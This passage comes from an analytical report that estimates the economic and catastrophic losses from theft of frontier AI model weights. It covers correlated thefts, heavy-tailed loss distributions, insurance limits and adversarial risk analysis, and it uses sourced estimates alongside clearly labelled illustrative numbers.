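On these figures, if a thief published the weights of a model already available through a public API, the added harm would be $67.9 billion a year. It would be nearly twice that, close to the full $135.8 billion, if the developer had never released the model.

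The factor of two between open weights and public access is an assumption, and Anterola and colleagues describe all the scalars as their own priors. They argue that people can copy open weights, retrain them and strip their safeguards. That is a good reason to set the scalar above 1, but they have no measurement to support a value of 2. If it were 1.2, the gap would be $13.6 billion, and if it were 3, the gap would be $135.8 billion.

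The $67.9 billion is also uncertain. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divide that total among ten types of attack, choosing the inputs so that they add up to $500 billion. They assume, for example, 80 million attempts a year to take over accounts by phishing, each costing the victim $10,000 if it succeeds. AI adds 20% more attempts, and 12% of the added attempts succeed, so the added harm is:

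80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

In the model, AI raises the phishing success rate from 10% to 12%, but only for the added attempts. If the rate for existing phishers also rose to 12%, the added harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion. But the model also leaves out any help that AI gives to defenders, which would lower the total.

The full $67.9 billion gap is probably too high an estimate for weight theft. About $50 billion of the public-API figure comes from phishing, ordinary malware and similar crimes. The method produces almost the same amount for a weaker model that could not complete a simulated attack on a company network. Criminals can already get models of that kind lawfully, so stealing a frontier model would add little to those crimes. The part that depends on frontier abilities is about $18 billion a year with public access. With a scalar of 2, the gap between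 public access and open weights is another $18 billion.

The smaller figure, $18 billion, assumes that 60% of the added AI-assisted attacks on large companies succeed, a rate from tests on a simulated network. Multiplying SaferAI's probabilities for the separate steps gives a success rate of 8.4%, which would reduce the estimate to about $2.5 billion. Anterola and colleagues note this sevenfold disagreement but don't resolve it.

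### Epidemics and the price of a death

The gravest misuse of a stolen model would kill people, and the evidence about this risk is mostly expert opinion. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 skilled forecasters about human-caused epidemics, whether accidental or deliberate. The median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of one that killed more than 100,000 people. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of leading virologists on a test of practical problem-solving, but fell back to 0.4% if developers also kept such models proprietary and well guarded and governments required checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A theft could defeat the developers' safeguards but not the checks on DNA orders.

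Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method to biological weapons and concluded that the evidence is too thin to support a numerical estimate. No validated test covers every stage of a biological attack, and some of the obstacles are physical, so AI affects them less. The survey's percentages are best understood as informed opinions about an event with almost no precedent.

To combine deaths with financial losses, an analyst needs to assign each death a dollar value. Governments do this with the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from some hazard, and each would pay $137 to remove it. Together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. Researchers infer such amounts from surveys and from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs.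 The US Department of Transportation, which uses the measure to judge safety rules, set it at $13.7 million for 2024.

At $13.7 million per death, 100,000 deaths cost $1.37 trillion, not counting illness or lost output among the survivors. California's SB 53 also implicitly compares deaths with money, because it defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Fifty deaths at the same value come to $685 million, so the law's two thresholds are of similar size.

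The measure works best for the small, separate risks that researchers derive it from. The amount people will pay to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying is a poor guide to what they would pay to prevent an epidemic that might also kill their families and close their hospitals. The measure also rises with income. An analyst who used local values would find that a theft costs less when its victims are poor, so many prefer one value for everyone. Anterola and colleagues avoid the difficulty by counting biological harm in casualties, which is a reasonable choice for a regulator but doesn't work for an analyst who wants a single expected loss in dollars.

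### Why a lost national lead has no price

If a state steals a model and keeps it secret, the victim's country may lose part of its lead in AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a more extreme loss, in which a country can't get advanced models at all. Its companies become less productive than competitors abroad and easier to attack. A country whose model is stolen still has the model, so it loses only some of its advantage over the country that stole it.

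A national lead in AI has no market price. Government spending on chip subsidies or export controls gives a rough idea of how much governments value a lead, but they have other reasons for that spending too. The value of a lead also depends on events that the theft doesn't determine. A four-month lead might matter a great deal in a military crisis but not at all in a quiet year.

The size of the loss also depends on whose losses the analyst counts. The thief's country may gain what the United States loses. An American official would count only the American loss. Someone adding up the effects on the whole world might find that the gains and losses nearly cancel out, or that both countries are worse off because the theft made them race harder and take more risks.

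Splitting the question into steps doesn't solve these problems. A lost lead is a diffuse risk that builds up through cascading effects over time, and SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the general method behind the nine cyber models, does not claim that the method works for such risks.

If an analyst leaves strategic loss out of the total without mentioning it, the estimate in effect counts that loss as zero. The analyst can still describe the loss next to the dollar estimate, for instance as the number of months by which the theft shortens the lead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk managers do not have to express every risk as a single value, though it finds little guidance on how to present several interacting scenarios clearly.

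### External loss in the worked example

The worked example can now include external loss. As before, the inputs are inventions for illustration. Suppose that a stolen model has a 10% chance of spreading to criminals, that anyone who wants to misuse it can then find a way to run it, and that it adds $10 billion a year of cyber harm beyond what lawful models allow. With a window of four months, the expected cyber loss per theft is:

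0.10 × $10 billion × 4/12 = $0.33 billion

Suppose also that each theft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, equivalent to about 73,000 deaths at the value above. This adds $1 billion to the expected external loss, bringing it to about $1.33 billion per theft, compared with an average private loss of $1.6 billion. The possible catastrophe accounts for three-quarters of the expected external loss, so the total depends heavily on how an analyst treats it. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected external loss would be $0.43 billion, and if it were 1 in 100, the loss would be $10.3 billion.

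The epidemic survey allows a rough comparison with the 1 in 1,000 figure. The median expert's estimate of the annual risk was 1.2 percentage points higher if AI matched leading virologists, which is 0.4 points over four months. With a 10% chance that the model spreads, the added risk is 0.04% per theft, or 1 in 2,500. That is lower than the example's figure, which covers every kind of catastrophe, not only epidemics. The 1 in 2,500 estimate may still be too high, because it assumes that no other available model has the same ability. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that one of OpenAI's models already seemed to match leading virologists on the test in 2025.

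The published estimates can also replace the invented $10 billion. Each row in the table below changes only one input.

| Input changed (illustration only) | Expected cyber loss per theft |
|---|---|
| None | $0.33 billion |
| Added harm of $1 billion a year, the low end of the worm model by Halstead and Righetti | $0.03 billion |
| Added harm of $18 billion a year, the frontier part of the gap in Anterola and colleagues | $0.60 billion |
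| Added harm of $67.9 billion a year, the whole of that gap | $2.26 billion |
| Window of seven months | $0.58 billion |
| 30% chance of spread | $1.00 billion |

Anterola and colleagues' two estimates of added harm differ only in whether they include crimes for which a free model would have been enough. This choice changes the expected cyber loss almost fourfold, which is more than the effect of either lengthening the window to seven months or tripling the chance of spread. The worm model's low estimate of the loss is much smaller, partly because the model covers only one kind of attack.

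The 10% chance of spread is an average across thieves who would behave very differently. It could arise as follows:

| Thief (illustration only) | Share of first thefts | Chance of spread | Expected cyber loss per theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3: criminal syndicates, insiders | 17% | 50% | $1.67 billion |
| OC4: standard state operations | 42% | 3% | $0.10 billion |
| OC5: top-priority state operations | 42% | 1% | $0.03 billion |
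| Average | | 10% | $0.33 billion |

With these inputs, OC3 attackers commit a sixth of the thefts but cause five-sixths of the expected cyber loss. A defence that stopped only criminals and insiders would hardly reduce how often the weights are stolen, but it would prevent most of the criminal misuse. The low figures for states exclude espionage, sabotage and the loss of a national lead, which are the main harms expected from a state that doesn't share its copy.

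## Correlated and catastrophic losses

In the worked example, one theft in a thousand leads to a catastrophe, yet catastrophes account for three-quarters of the expected external loss. Losses in a single year can reach this scale in several ways. One theft may do far more damage than usual, because losses have a heavy tail. Several developers may lose their weights at once because they share a weakness. One stolen model may be used to harm thousands of victims who all run the same flawed software. These possibilities need to be modeled separately. If developers used different suppliers, for example, simultaneous thefts would become less likely, but a single stolen copy could do as much damage as before.

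### When developers share a weakness

Leading AI developers rent servers from a few cloud companies, and many use the same processors, open-source software and data-labelling contractors. The intruders who returned to Fireworks AI in October 2026 got in through a cloud provider. A flaw at a shared supplier could expose several developers in the same week.

Suppose, as an illustration, that ten developers each have a 10% chance of losing their weights in a year. If the thefts are independent, the probability of exactly k thefts is

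C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k developers out of ten. Adding up the results for five to ten thefts gives 0.16%, or about once in 600 years.

Now suppose that in 5% of years someone finds a flaw in a product that all ten use, and that each developer's risk in such a year is 70%. To keep the average at 10%, the risk in other years must be 6.8%, because 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 6.8% = 10%. Each developer is exactly as likely to lose its weights as before, but the industry's prospects are very different:

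| Ten developers (illustration only) | Independent thefts | Shared flaw in 5% of years |
|---|---|---|
| Average thefts per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no theft | 35% | 47% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.16% | 4.8% |
| Chance that all ten lose their weights | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 700 |
| 99th percentile of thefts | 4 | 8 |

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. They developed models of it for nuclear power stations, where a single fault can disable a safety system and its backups together. In the simplest model, the beta-factor model, a fixed share (β) of each component's failures comes from causes that disable every component at once. The calculation above follows the binomial failure rate model, in which a shock occasionally occurs and each component then fails with the same probability.

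The 4.8% chance of five or more thefts depends almost entirely on how often the shared flaw appears, because that many thefts are 95% likely in years with the flaw and very unlikely otherwise. If the flaw appeared in 1% of years, the chance would fall to 1.1%, still more than six times the figure for independent thefts.

Past experience provides little evidence about that frequency. The earlier count of 20 developer-years, from five companies over four years, is reasonable for weaknesses particular to each company, but for a flaw that would expose all five, the record covers only four years. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75 a year, and a flaw with a 5% yearly chance of appearing would have an 81% chance of not appearing in four years. An analyst would learn more by listing the suppliers that developers share and working out what an intruder at each one could reach.

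One theft can also make another less likely. A state that has already stolen one leading model may not think a similar one is worth a second operation. Because the models are similar, five simultaneous thefts would probably do less than five times the external harm of one. The developers' private losses overlap less, since each developer has its own customers to lose and its own investigation to pay for.

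### When one model reaches many victims

A stolen model that found a flaw in a widely used program could help criminals attack as many organisations at once as the WannaCry worm did in 2017. On 12 May that year, staff in Britain's National Health Service found a demand for $300 in bitcoin on their computers. The worm was spreading across 150 countries at the time, according to Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*. The victims had little in common except unpatched software.

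Suppose that 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of suffering such an attack in a year. The average number of victims is then 100 a year, whether or not the attacks are correlated. If the attacks are independent, between 70 and 130 companies will suffer one in almost every year. If the whole risk comes from a worm that strikes once a century and hits every company, there will be no victims in 99 years and 10,000 in the other.

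For most natural disasters, distance limits this kind of correlation. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* that a hurricane in southern Florida does little harm in California, and they doubt that anyone can be as confident that distance limits the harm from a cyberattack. An insurer can spread its hurricane risk by selling policies in both states, but to spread its cyber risk it would need customers who use different software.

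### Averages that do not settle

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, a type of power law. If losses start at a minimum of θ, the probability that one exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (θ ÷ x)^α

The exponent α measures how quickly large losses become rare. When α is 2, a loss ten times larger is 100 times rarer. When α is 1, it is only ten times rarer. The mean is

αθ ÷ (α − 1)

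as long as α is greater than 1. With a minimum loss of $1 billion, the results are:

| Exponent α (illustration only) | Median loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2 | $1.4 billion | $2 billion |
| 1.5 | $1.6 billion | $3 billion |
| 1.1 | $1.9 billion | $11 billion |
| 1.01 | $2.0 billion | $101 billion |
| 1 or less | $2.0 billion or more | infinite |

As α falls from 3 to 1, a typical loss barely changes but the mean grows without limit. Any record of past losses has a finite average, but when the mean is infinite, that average never settles, because as the record gets longer, an occasional loss is large enough to pull it up again.

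No real loss is infinite. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept that the world contains a finite amount of money, but argue that infinite-mean models often fit observed losses better than the alternatives. The developer's private loss cannot exceed the company's value, but the only comparable limit on external loss is the world's wealth and population.

### What past cyber losses look like

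In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2008), Maillart and Sornette studied 956 incidents between 2000 and 2008 in which organisations lost people's personal data. For incidents that exposed more than about 70,000 identities, they estimated a power-law tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The estimate was stable over time and across businesses, universities, government agencies and medical institutions. With an exponent below 1, a few giant breaches dominate the total number of identities exposed, and that total grows faster than the number of breaches. Doubling the period of observation multiplies the total by about 2.7, even if breaches are no more frequent.

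They also found a limit to the size of a breach, since a breach can't expose records that the organisation doesn't hold. The largest breaches grew roughly as the organisation's number of employees to the power of 1.3, so an employer ten times as large could lose about 20 times as many identities.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, examined 2,253 American breaches of all sizes. They tried more than 20 distributions, and only the lognormal, which always has a finite mean, fitted acceptably. However, the fit was poorer for breaches of more than a million records, and they consider Maillart and Sornette's power law indistinguishable from the tail of their lognormal. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) similarly reports that a lognormal tail and a Pareto tail with an upper limit fit about equally well.

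Forecasts of data breaches show how much can depend on rare, extreme events. In September 2015, one model gave a 16% chance of a malicious breach of at least 130 million records within three years. Within that time, Yahoo disclosed that a 2013 breach had exposed nearly 3 billion accounts. A single event with a 16% forecast is weak evidence against the model, but the breach was more than 20 times larger than any in the published table of forecasts.

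Converting records to dollars can affect the exponent. Edwards and colleagues compare two cost models. In one, each record costs $201, which leaves the exponent of 0.7 unchanged. In the other, cost rises with the number of records to the power of about 0.76, so the exponent for dollars is 0.7 ÷ 0.76, or 0.92. If Maillart and Sornette's exponent were 0.8, at the upper end of their range, the second model would give a dollar exponent of about 1.05 and therefore a finite mean.

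Studies of financial losses mostly find an infinite mean. *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) used cyber losses from a database of operational losses to separate "cyber risks of daily life" from extreme ones. Chen and Wang give its exponents as 0.6 to 0.7, similar to those for accidents at nuclear power stations. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) estimated exponents mostly below 0.5. The 719 malicious data breaches in its sample had a median loss of about $0.5 million and a mean of about $25 million.

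*Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) used three databases and also found an infinite mean loss in most cases. Over two decades, the number of malicious incidents grew exponentially and the tail of their loss distribution became heavier, but the typical loss did not clearly change.

By contrast, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) finds a heavy tail but a finite expected loss in complaints to the French gendarmerie, a police force. People who complain to the police are a different population from the companies whose losses reach the news, which may explain some of the difference.

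Selection could distort all these results. Malavasi and colleagues started with more than 132,000 incidents but could use only 3,792, because the rest lacked a known loss or details of the company. Companies may hide small losses, and journalists prefer to report large ones. Eling and colleagues tested for this by comparing incidents shortly before and after American states required companies to disclose breaches, and found no clear change in the losses or in the kind of company affected. This finding is reassuring about American breaches of personal data, but not about thefts of trade secrets, which those laws don't cover.

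### Extending the curve beyond the data

Analysts can use extreme-value theory to estimate losses larger than any on record. In the peaks-over-threshold method, they set a high threshold, discard every loss below it and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the rest. They use this distribution because of a theorem that, for a wide range of loss distributions, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto, whatever the smaller losses look like.

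Analysts often estimate the exponent with the Hill estimator. They divide each loss above a threshold by that threshold, take the logarithms, average them and invert the result. Suppose four losses exceed a threshold of $10 million: $12 million, $20 million, $40 million and $100 million. The logarithms of 1.2, 2, 4 and 10 average 1.14, so the estimated exponent is 0.88, which implies an infinite mean. Removing the $100 million loss raises the estimate to 1.33, which implies a finite mean. Real studies use many more losses, but the estimate still depends on a few of them and on where the analyst sets the threshold. Eling and colleagues found that two standard ways of choosing the threshold gave very different exponents for the number of accounts affected in one of their databases.

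Small errors in the tail exponent cause very large errors in the estimated size of the most extreme events. Maillart and Sornette's estimate applies to breaches that expose more than 70,000 identities. With an exponent of 0.8, the largest 0.1% of these breaches would each expose at least 390 million identities. With 0.7, the minimum is 1.35 billion, and with 0.6 it is 7 billion, which is most of the world's population.

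The choice of distribution matters as much. In the worked example, the developer has a 5% chance of losing more than $5 billion if a theft occurs. Under the lognormal distribution, its chance of losing more than $50 billion is about 1 in 31,000. If losses above $5 billion instead followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.7, the chance would be 1 in 100. An analyst would need far more thefts than anyone has recorded to tell which distribution is right.

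Henderson and colleagues have tried to extend the record of cyber catastrophes by adding smaller events. An earlier study had listed 24 catastrophes in 30 years, each costing at least $800 million, but only six fell in the last decade, too few to test a distribution. Henderson's team therefore looked for "cyber kittens", events with several victims but losses below $1 billion. They used a language model to group insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 by common cause, and found more than 150 kittens and four known catastrophes, including the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024. Because the claims didn't show total economic losses, they ranked events by the number of victims.

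A power law was a plausible fit, with each tenfold increase in size making an event five to seven times rarer. Extrapolating from this, they expect an event 100 times larger than the largest in those years about once in 206 years, costing $100 billion to $250 billion. They describe such an event as catastrophic but not extraordinary by the standards of other kinds of insurance.

The result is a problem for estimating the average loss. If events ten times larger are only about six times rarer, each tenfold increase in size adds more to the expected loss than the one before, so the expected loss is finite only if this pattern stops at some size. The forecast also assumes that future attacks will resemble those of 2020 to 2024, when criminals did not have a stolen frontier model.

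An analyst can't apply these methods directly to weight theft, because there is no loss data to fit. Using an exponent from data breaches means assuming that the harm from stolen models will vary as widely as the harm from stolen records. That assumption seems more plausible for fraud and ransomware than for epidemics.

### A catastrophe beyond the 99.9th percentile

At the worked example's rates, a $1 trillion catastrophe happens in about 0.02% of years, or about once in 4,700 years. In about 2% of years, the model spreads to criminals but causes no catastrophe, at a cost of $3.3 billion.

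The 99.9th percentile of annual external loss is also $3.3 billion, and it would be the same if no catastrophe were possible or if the catastrophe cost $10 trillion. The tail value at risk for the worst 0.1% of years does reflect the catastrophe. It is about $216 billion, nearly all of it from the one-fifth of those years in which the catastrophe happens.

A simulation can also miss the catastrophe by chance. A run of 10,000 simulated years should contain about two catastrophes, but 12% of runs will contain none. The estimated mean external loss is $0.07 billion a year in a run with no catastrophes, about $0.27 billion with two, and $0.47 billion with four. An analyst can avoid this noise by calculating the expected catastrophic loss separately, as probability times loss, and adding it to the simulated mean of the other losses.

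A regulator could also limit how often catastrophes may happen, without putting a price on them. American aviation rules do this. According to Murray and colleagues, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Aircraft makers can support such claims by testing parts and counting failures, but nobody can yet support a claim that stolen weights would cause a catastrophe only once in 4,700 years.

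### Weitzman's argument and Nordhaus's reply

The worked example fixes the cost of a catastrophe at $1 trillion. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that when nobody knows how bad the worst outcome could be, the expected harm can be unlimited. His argument concerns people's welfare, not dollars, and it has four premises:

1. Future consumption is uncertain. Write it as e^Y times today's level, so that a catastrophe corresponds to a very negative Y.
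2. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Weitzman uses a common formula in which its value is consumption to the power of −η. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable, and the value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
3. Nobody knows how widely Y can vary. People must estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and their prior beliefs don't rule out very large values.
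4. People allow for this ignorance by averaging over every spread that might be true. Averaging bell curves in this way gives a distribution with heavier tails, known as Student's t.

The expected value of one extra unit of future consumption is the average of e^(−ηY). If Y followed a normal distribution with a known mean μ and standard deviation s, this average would be e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite. Under a Student's t distribution it is infinite, because as outcomes get worse, e^(−ηY) grows faster than their probability shrinks. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them makes the average finite. Taken literally, this implies that people should give up almost everything today to have slightly more in the worst possible future.

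Weight theft fits the third premise well, since nobody has observed a catastrophe caused by a stolen model. But the argument would apply to security spending only if a theft made the worst outcomes more likely.

William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, replied that the result holds only when a sufficiently heavy tail is combined with an unlimited value of consumption near zero. If either is missing, the expectation is finite. He considered the unlimited value implausible because it implies that society would pay almost any price to remove even a minute chance of extinction, for instance from an asteroid. People instead accept small risks of death every day for modest benefits.

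The objection removes the infinity, but Weitzman, who accepted that some limit exists, argued that the answer then depends on where the analyst puts it. Suppose that one theft in a thousand still leads to a catastrophe, as in the worked example, and that catastrophic losses start at $1 trillion and follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.7. Suppose also that the analyst counts any loss above a cap as equal to the cap.

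| Cap on the loss (illustration only) | Expected catastrophic loss per theft |
|---|---|
| $1 trillion, as in the original example | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $4.3 billion |
| $100 trillion, a little under a year of world output | $11 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | $24 billion |
| $110,000 trillion, everyone alive at $13.7 million each | $106 billion |

Raising the cap from $1 trillion to the highest figure multiplies the expected loss by about 100, although the chance of a catastrophe doesn't change. With an exponent of 1.5, the cap would matter much less. The expected loss would be $2.8 billion with a cap of $100 trillion and $3.0 billion with no cap. An analyst who caps losses therefore has to report both the cap and the exponent. Chen and Wang warn that capping an infinite-mean model can give unstable or even misleading results.

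The cap can't be estimated reliably from data either. Statisticians using data on breaches up to 2015 estimated that the largest possible breach was about 200 million records, but Yahoo soon disclosed a larger one. The 2019 study of data breaches puts the maximum in the tens of billions.

### Why bank regulators gave up

Banks have tried to measure extreme losses with internal models, and they had far more data than AI developers do. Under the Basel II rules of the 2000s, a bank could use its own model to set the capital it held against operational losses, which include fraud, system failures and cyberattacks. The capital had to cover a year's losses with 99.9% probability. As Malavasi and colleagues explain, the model had to combine the bank's own losses, losses at other banks, expert scenarios, and factors describing the bank's business and controls.

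The rules required only a few years of internal data, so banks estimated a once-in-a-thousand-years loss from a very short record. The data were also unfavourable, since an analysis cited by Chen and Wang estimated an exponent below 1 for losses in six of eight lines of banking business, though significantly so in only two.

In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed withdrawing the internal models, and it confirmed the decision in 2017. It objected that the models were too complex and that banks built them in too many different ways. Two banks with similar risks could report very different capital needs, and investors and supervisors were losing confidence in the results. The replacement is a formula based mainly on a bank's income. It also adjusts for the bank's average losses over the previous ten years, though national regulators may leave out this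 adjustment.

The new formula's results are easier to compare and harder to manipulate, but they respond only weakly to changes in a bank's risk. A similar rule for AI developers would have the same drawback, because a company that improved its security from SL3 to SL4 would face the same charge unless its income changed. But if a regulator asked developers to model their own 99.9th percentile losses, they would have even less evidence to work from than the banks had.

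### What insurers will and will not cover

Insurance works best when many customers face small, independent risks. Pooling these risks usually helps because a bad year for one customer is an ordinary year for the rest. When the exponent is below 1, however, pooling can make very large losses more likely for each insurer. Suppose ten insurers each hold one such risk and agree to share all ten equally. Each is now exposed to ten risks but pays only a tenth of any loss, so a loss must be ten times larger to cost it the same amount as before. With an exponent of 1.5, losses ten times larger are about 32 times rarer, so sharing cuts an insurer's chance of a given very large loss by two-thirds. With an exponent of 0.7, they are only five times rarer, so sharing doubles that chance. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) notes that earlier research had established that cyber risks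 were heavy-tailed and dependent, but had not given insurers a proven way to decide which were worth pooling.

Insurers avoid this problem by limiting what each policy pays. This makes the insurer's loss finite, but the customer bears any loss above the limit. Large companies buy cover in a "tower", a stack of policies in which each layer pays once the one below is exhausted. Henderson and colleagues say that breaches at Marriott and Capital One probably exhausted towers of $350 million and $400 million. In the worked example, a $400 million tower would pay about $375 million per theft on average, less than a quarter of the developer's average loss of $1.6 billion. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower.

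Policy limits cap each claim, but many claims can come at once, so an insurer also limits accumulation, the total it could owe after a single event. Suppose an insurer sells $100 million of theft cover to each of the ten developers in the earlier illustration, and every theft produces a full claim. It pays $100 million in an average year. Its once-in-a-century payout is $400 million if thefts are independent but $800 million with the shared flaw. If premiums cover only the average payout, the insurer needs another $300 million of capital to cover the once-in-a-century payout in the first case and $700 million in the second. It could reduce the difference by limiting how many developers it insures that depend on the same cloud company, or by passing part of the risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers. Cyber insurers already pass on an unusually large share of their business, according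 to Henderson and colleagues.

Insurers also exclude some losses. After the NotPetya worm of 2017, which Western governments attributed to Russia, several insurers cited war exclusions and refused to pay the drug company Merck for losses of about $1.4 billion. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that those exclusions didn't apply, and the parties later settled. By then Lloyd's of London had told insurers in its market to write clearer terms. Since March 2023, it has required their stand-alone cyber policies to exclude war and any state-backed attack that seriously impairs another state's ability to function or defend itself.

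An intelligence agency that quietly copied a model would probably not trigger that minimum exclusion, although individual policies can exclude more. Either the insurer or the developer could find it difficult to prove who did it. More fundamentally, cyber policies typically cover investigations, lost income and claims over personal data, but not the lost value of a trade secret. The developer of a stolen model would therefore usually bear the competitive loss even if the insurer accepted the claim.

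In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer that adopts them could refuse to pay if people harmed by a stolen model sued the developer for injury or property damage. A developer's protection in 2026 therefore depends on its own contracts. Insurers can still sell separate AI cover at a price and limit they choose.

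Because insurance policies have limits and exclusions, companies and the public bear most of the extreme losses. Eling and colleagues cite evidence that more than 90% of cyber losses are uninsured. They argue that insurers offer less cover because losses are heavy-tailed, and that companies buy less because their information about the threat is outdated.

Governments sometimes take on losses that insurers won't. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress extended in 2019 to the end of 2027, shares insurers' losses from attacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism. Cyberattacks can qualify, but the act must be violent or dangerous, cause damage and aim to coerce the public or influence the government. A secret theft of weights would almost certainly not qualify, though misuse of the stolen model might if the attackers had a political aim. In Britain, the state-backed reinsurer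 Pool Re covers physical damage from terrorist cyberattacks, so it would not cover attacks by ordinary criminals.

Nuclear power provides another precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each US nuclear plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, and the law limits the industry's liability beyond that. AI developers could create a similar pool, but a flaw they shared would weaken it, because many of the contributing companies would have just lost their own weights.

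## Attackers who respond to the defence

Attackers, unlike hurricanes, can adapt to defences. An intelligence agency that finds one developer's network too hard to enter may recruit an employee, wait for a new software flaw or try another developer. The number of attempts and their chance of success therefore depend partly on the defence, although both are fixed in the worked example. This assumption matters little when an analyst estimates this year's loss under this year's defences, but much more when the analyst changes one control and recalculates, because the attackers may change their plans in response.

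### Four faults in a familiar formula

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has assessed terrorism risk with a formula that closely resembles FAIR's:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) makes four objections to the formula in its title. The formula ignores correlations among its factors, its results for separate targets don't add up to a total, its scores don't show how best to divide a budget among defences, and its inputs are subjective and ambiguous. Threat is the probability of an attack, and vulnerability and consequence are FAIR's susceptibility and loss magnitude under different names, so most objections to the formula also apply to FAIR.

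The worked example can show why correlation matters. Its OC4 attackers make two attempts a year and succeed 5% of the time, which gives 0.10 expected thefts a year. Suppose the 5% is an average of 9% during six months when the developer is moving to a new data centre and 1% during the rest of the year. If the attackers notice the move and make both attempts during it, the expected number of thefts is 2 × 9%, or 0.18. Multiplying the two averages would still give 0.10, little more than half the true rate.

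Adding up the risks at separate sites can mislead when an attacker can choose between them. If a developer keeps identical copies of the weights in two data centres, an analyst who scores each site and adds the scores will conclude that securing one site removes half the risk. Securing one site may remove almost none of the risk, because a thief needs only one copy and can steal it from the other site.

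### Whether to assign probabilities to an attacker's choices

DHS used a more elaborate model in its 2006 bioterrorism assessment, which covered the deliberate release of 28 biological agents. The model followed each attack through a series of stages, and experts supplied the probability of each choice the terrorists might make. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, objected that such a probability "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It said analysts should start from the attackers' goals, resources and knowledge of the defences, then work out what they would do.

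The committee also found mathematical mistakes and advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected them. It accepted a role for expert judgement but objected to relying on judgement alone to predict what an intelligent adversary would do. It also criticised the assessment for allowing several attacks in a row with the same inputs, because it expected every assumption to change after the first attack. This criticism supports counting only the first theft when estimating losses from stolen model weights.

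Ezell and colleagues defended the DHS approach in a 2010 article, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They called expected consequences a useful first indicator of risk and argued that every probability expresses what analysts currently know, whether it concerns a terrorist or a hurricane. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts assessing the chance of an attack already consider what terrorists know.

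Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply with small invented examples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. He chooses the middle one, so the attacks the experts ranked as most likely never happen. In another example, an unsure attacker tries whichever attack the defender considers most likely to succeed, so any ranking, even a random one, comes true.

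Keeping the analysis secret would prevent both problems, though AI developers that publish risk reports give attackers part of it. Secrecy does not help against an attacker who waits for a good opportunity. Suppose the chance of stealing the weights varies from week to week, with every value from 0 to 20% equally likely. An attacker who picks a week at random succeeds 10% of the time, while one who waits for a chance of at least 18% succeeds 19% of the time, though only one week in ten offers that chance. Susceptibility is almost twice as high for the patient attacker against the same defence.

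### What the attacker knows and the defender doesn't

Brown and Cox's most important example involves two targets. The attacker and the defender both know that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender hasn't prepared for it. The defender can prepare heavily for one attack, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker can carry out only one attack and cares only about whether it succeeds.

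B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so the defender seems to do best by preparing heavily for it. But the attacker may be able to investigate before choosing. If he finds that B will fail, he switches to A. The expected deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's inputs, are:

| What the attacker can learn first | Heavy defence against B | Light defence against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
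| Whether B will succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will succeed (he prefers A if both will) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defender can't choose the right column without knowing which row applies. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. Here that is the light defence against both, because its expected deaths never exceed 144,000. If the attacker has learned nothing, it leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than the best defence for that case.

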